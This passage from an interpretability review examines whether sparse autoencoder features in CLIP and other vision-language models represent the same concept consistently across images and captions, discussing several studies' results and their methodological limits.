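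| Method | Reconstruction error | Correct caption ranked first | Correct image ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared SAE with sharing penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, not paired | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs, paired afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

The unpaired SAEs fail because their features are in arbitrary order, so the tenth feature in one is unrelated to the tenth in the other. Pairing more than doubles the success rate of the shared SAEs at finding captions and images, though the sharing penalty does slightly better on ImageNet.

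The pair is still two features rather than a single unit that responds to both modalities. Lee and colleagues paired them because they fire together, so the pair's invariance is partly a result of how it was chosen. Correlated features can also represent different concepts. The image feature might represent players on a field and the caption feature the sport in general, which could explain some of the angle between them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that pairing by correlation may be less accurate when images and captions match poorly.

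### When a shared feature has two meanings

A feature can also fire for both modalities but mean something different in each. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which, like LLaVA, processes pieces of images and text in the same layers. They used language models to describe what activated each feature in images and in text, and to judge whether the two descriptions agreed.

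In layer 15, 68% of the features in an ordinary SAE were multimodal, but the judge found a consistent meaning for only 32% of those.

Liao and colleagues tried to improve this with a structured SAE. They divided each image into regions, using the positions of its patches and the model's attention between them. One penalty discourages a feature from firing in several regions, and another encourages the patches within a region to share a small set of features. In layer 15, the overlap between features and regions rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Part of this increase is expected, because they measured the overlap with regions produced by the same method they used in training.

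Among multimodal features in layer 15, the share with a consistent meaning rose from 32% to 35%, but the share of all features that were multimodal fell from 68% to 40%. Multiplying the two shares, features with a consistent meaning in both modalities fell from about 22% of the total to 14%. They also became less common in layers 10 and 20, and slightly more common in layer 5. One feature in the structured SAE responded to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text.

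Multimodal features also had lower MonoSemanticity scores for images than for text. In layer 15, the ordinary SAE's features averaged 0.492 for vision and 0.869 for language. The structured SAE raised these to 0.518 and 0.881. Liao and colleagues take the gap as a sign that single visual concepts are harder to learn. But two occurrences of the word "dog" are probably more alike than two photographs of dogs, so some of the gap may come from the measure. A feature that responds to one word in all its senses could also get a high language score.

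Yan and colleagues sorted CLIP's features by modality instead. For each feature, they averaged

image activation / (image activation + caption activation)

over matching pairs. They called a feature image-dominant if its average was more than one standard deviation above the mean for all features, text-dominant if it was more than one below, and cross-modal otherwise. They report that most features are cross-modal, but the rule makes this likely, since about two-thirds of any normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of its mean.

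For example, one image-dominant feature responded to partly ocean-blue objects, while the captions that activated it had little in common. A text-dominant feature responded to emotional language, such as "terrifying", and the images that activated it showed a wide variety of objects. Yan and colleagues suggest that text-dominant features tend to capture feelings, but they illustrate this with only two features. By contrast, the emotion neurons in the 2021 work respond to both faces and words.

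Removing features had a modest effect that mostly depended on modality. Removing the image-dominant features from photographs of people lowered the average probability of the original gender label from 0.834 to 0.785, while removing random features lowered it to 0.815. For captions, removing the text-dominant features lowered the probability from 0.709 to 0.639, and removing the image-dominant features made no difference.

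### Failures in both directions

These studies compare images with captions or other text input. None tests whether a feature responds to a written word inside a picture, as Goh and colleagues did for their neurons. A feature that does not respond to the caption "spider" might still respond to a photograph of the printed word, so the results apply to the 2021 neurons only by analogy.

With that caution, the two kinds of failure look like this:

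| Unit | In pictures | In text | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's waste-container neuron | Waste containers and necklaces | "Trash", "waste" and "garbage", printed in the picture | Selectivity |
| LLaVA's doughnut and carrot neuron | Doughnuts and carrots | Doughnuts and carrots, as text tokens | Selectivity |
| The ocean-blue SAE feature | Partly blue objects | Captions with no clear theme | Invariance across modalities |

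One clear example of a neuron that is invariant but not selective, and one of a neuron that is selective but not invariant, are enough to show that neither property guarantees the other. The examples of neurons that respond to several forms but mix concepts are fairly good, because a single strong response to an unrelated object is evidence against selectivity.

The evidence for features that are selective but not invariant is weaker. The evidence that the ocean-blue feature is selective comes from the images that activated it most, and those can leave out a second concept that also activates it. The 2,118 features that fired only for images in Kaushik and colleagues' test weren't invariant across modalities, but the test didn't establish that each responded to only one concept. The human recordings may be better evidence, since most of the units that responded to exactly one picture did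 not respond to its written name.

The properties can also occur together. Liao and colleagues describe a feature that responds to dogs in many settings and to the words "dog" and "puppy". We can't tell from these studies how common each combination is, because none measured precision and recall for the same features in both modalities.

### Whether the split comes from CLIP or from the SAE

Defenders of single-concept units can reply that the split comes from how researchers train SAEs. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few features, but not using the same feature for an image and its caption. Kaushik and colleagues make a version of this argument, and their penalty increased the number of shared features, which supports it.

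Lee and colleagues attribute more of the difference between image and caption directions to CLIP. They found different directions even when each modality had its own SAE, so competition for features within a shared SAE can't explain the difference. But two SAEs trained on the same images can also learn somewhat different directions if they start from different random values. Measuring the angles between matching features in two such SAEs would show how much of the 55-degree angle for baseball comes from training alone.

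The two explanations are compatible. Suppose CLIP represents baseball in two directions, one for images and one for captions, with a cosine similarity of 0.58. An SAE can learn one feature for each direction, so a caption activates a single feature at 1. It can also reuse the image feature for captions and add a second feature for the remainder of the caption direction, with activations of 0.58 and 0.81. The second description is equally accurate and shows the shared concept, but it uses two features per caption instead of one. The angle between the directions comes from CLIP, and the SAE's sparsity rule favours a separate feature for each direction.

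Kaushik and colleagues' results with different settings fit this explanation. With 64 active features, the standard SAE's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 35.7% to 32.6% and then 30.4% as the dictionary grew from 4 to 8 to 16 times the length of CLIP's vectors. Wider SAEs usually reconstruct activations better, so lost information probably didn't cause the drop. A larger dictionary has more room for separate image and caption features, and Lee and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, an SAE with enough room will keep them separate. But with 16 active features, accuracy showed no clear trend.

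Researchers could train sparse autoencoders on the last convolutional layer of RN50x4, which contains the neurons described in 2021, using photographs, drawings and images of written words. They could check whether pictures of spiders and the printed word "spider" activate the same feature, and repeat the test with several dictionary sizes and sparsity limits. If the two shared a feature in small dictionaries but not in large ones, the number of features that represent "spider" would depend on the researchers' settings as well as on CLIP.
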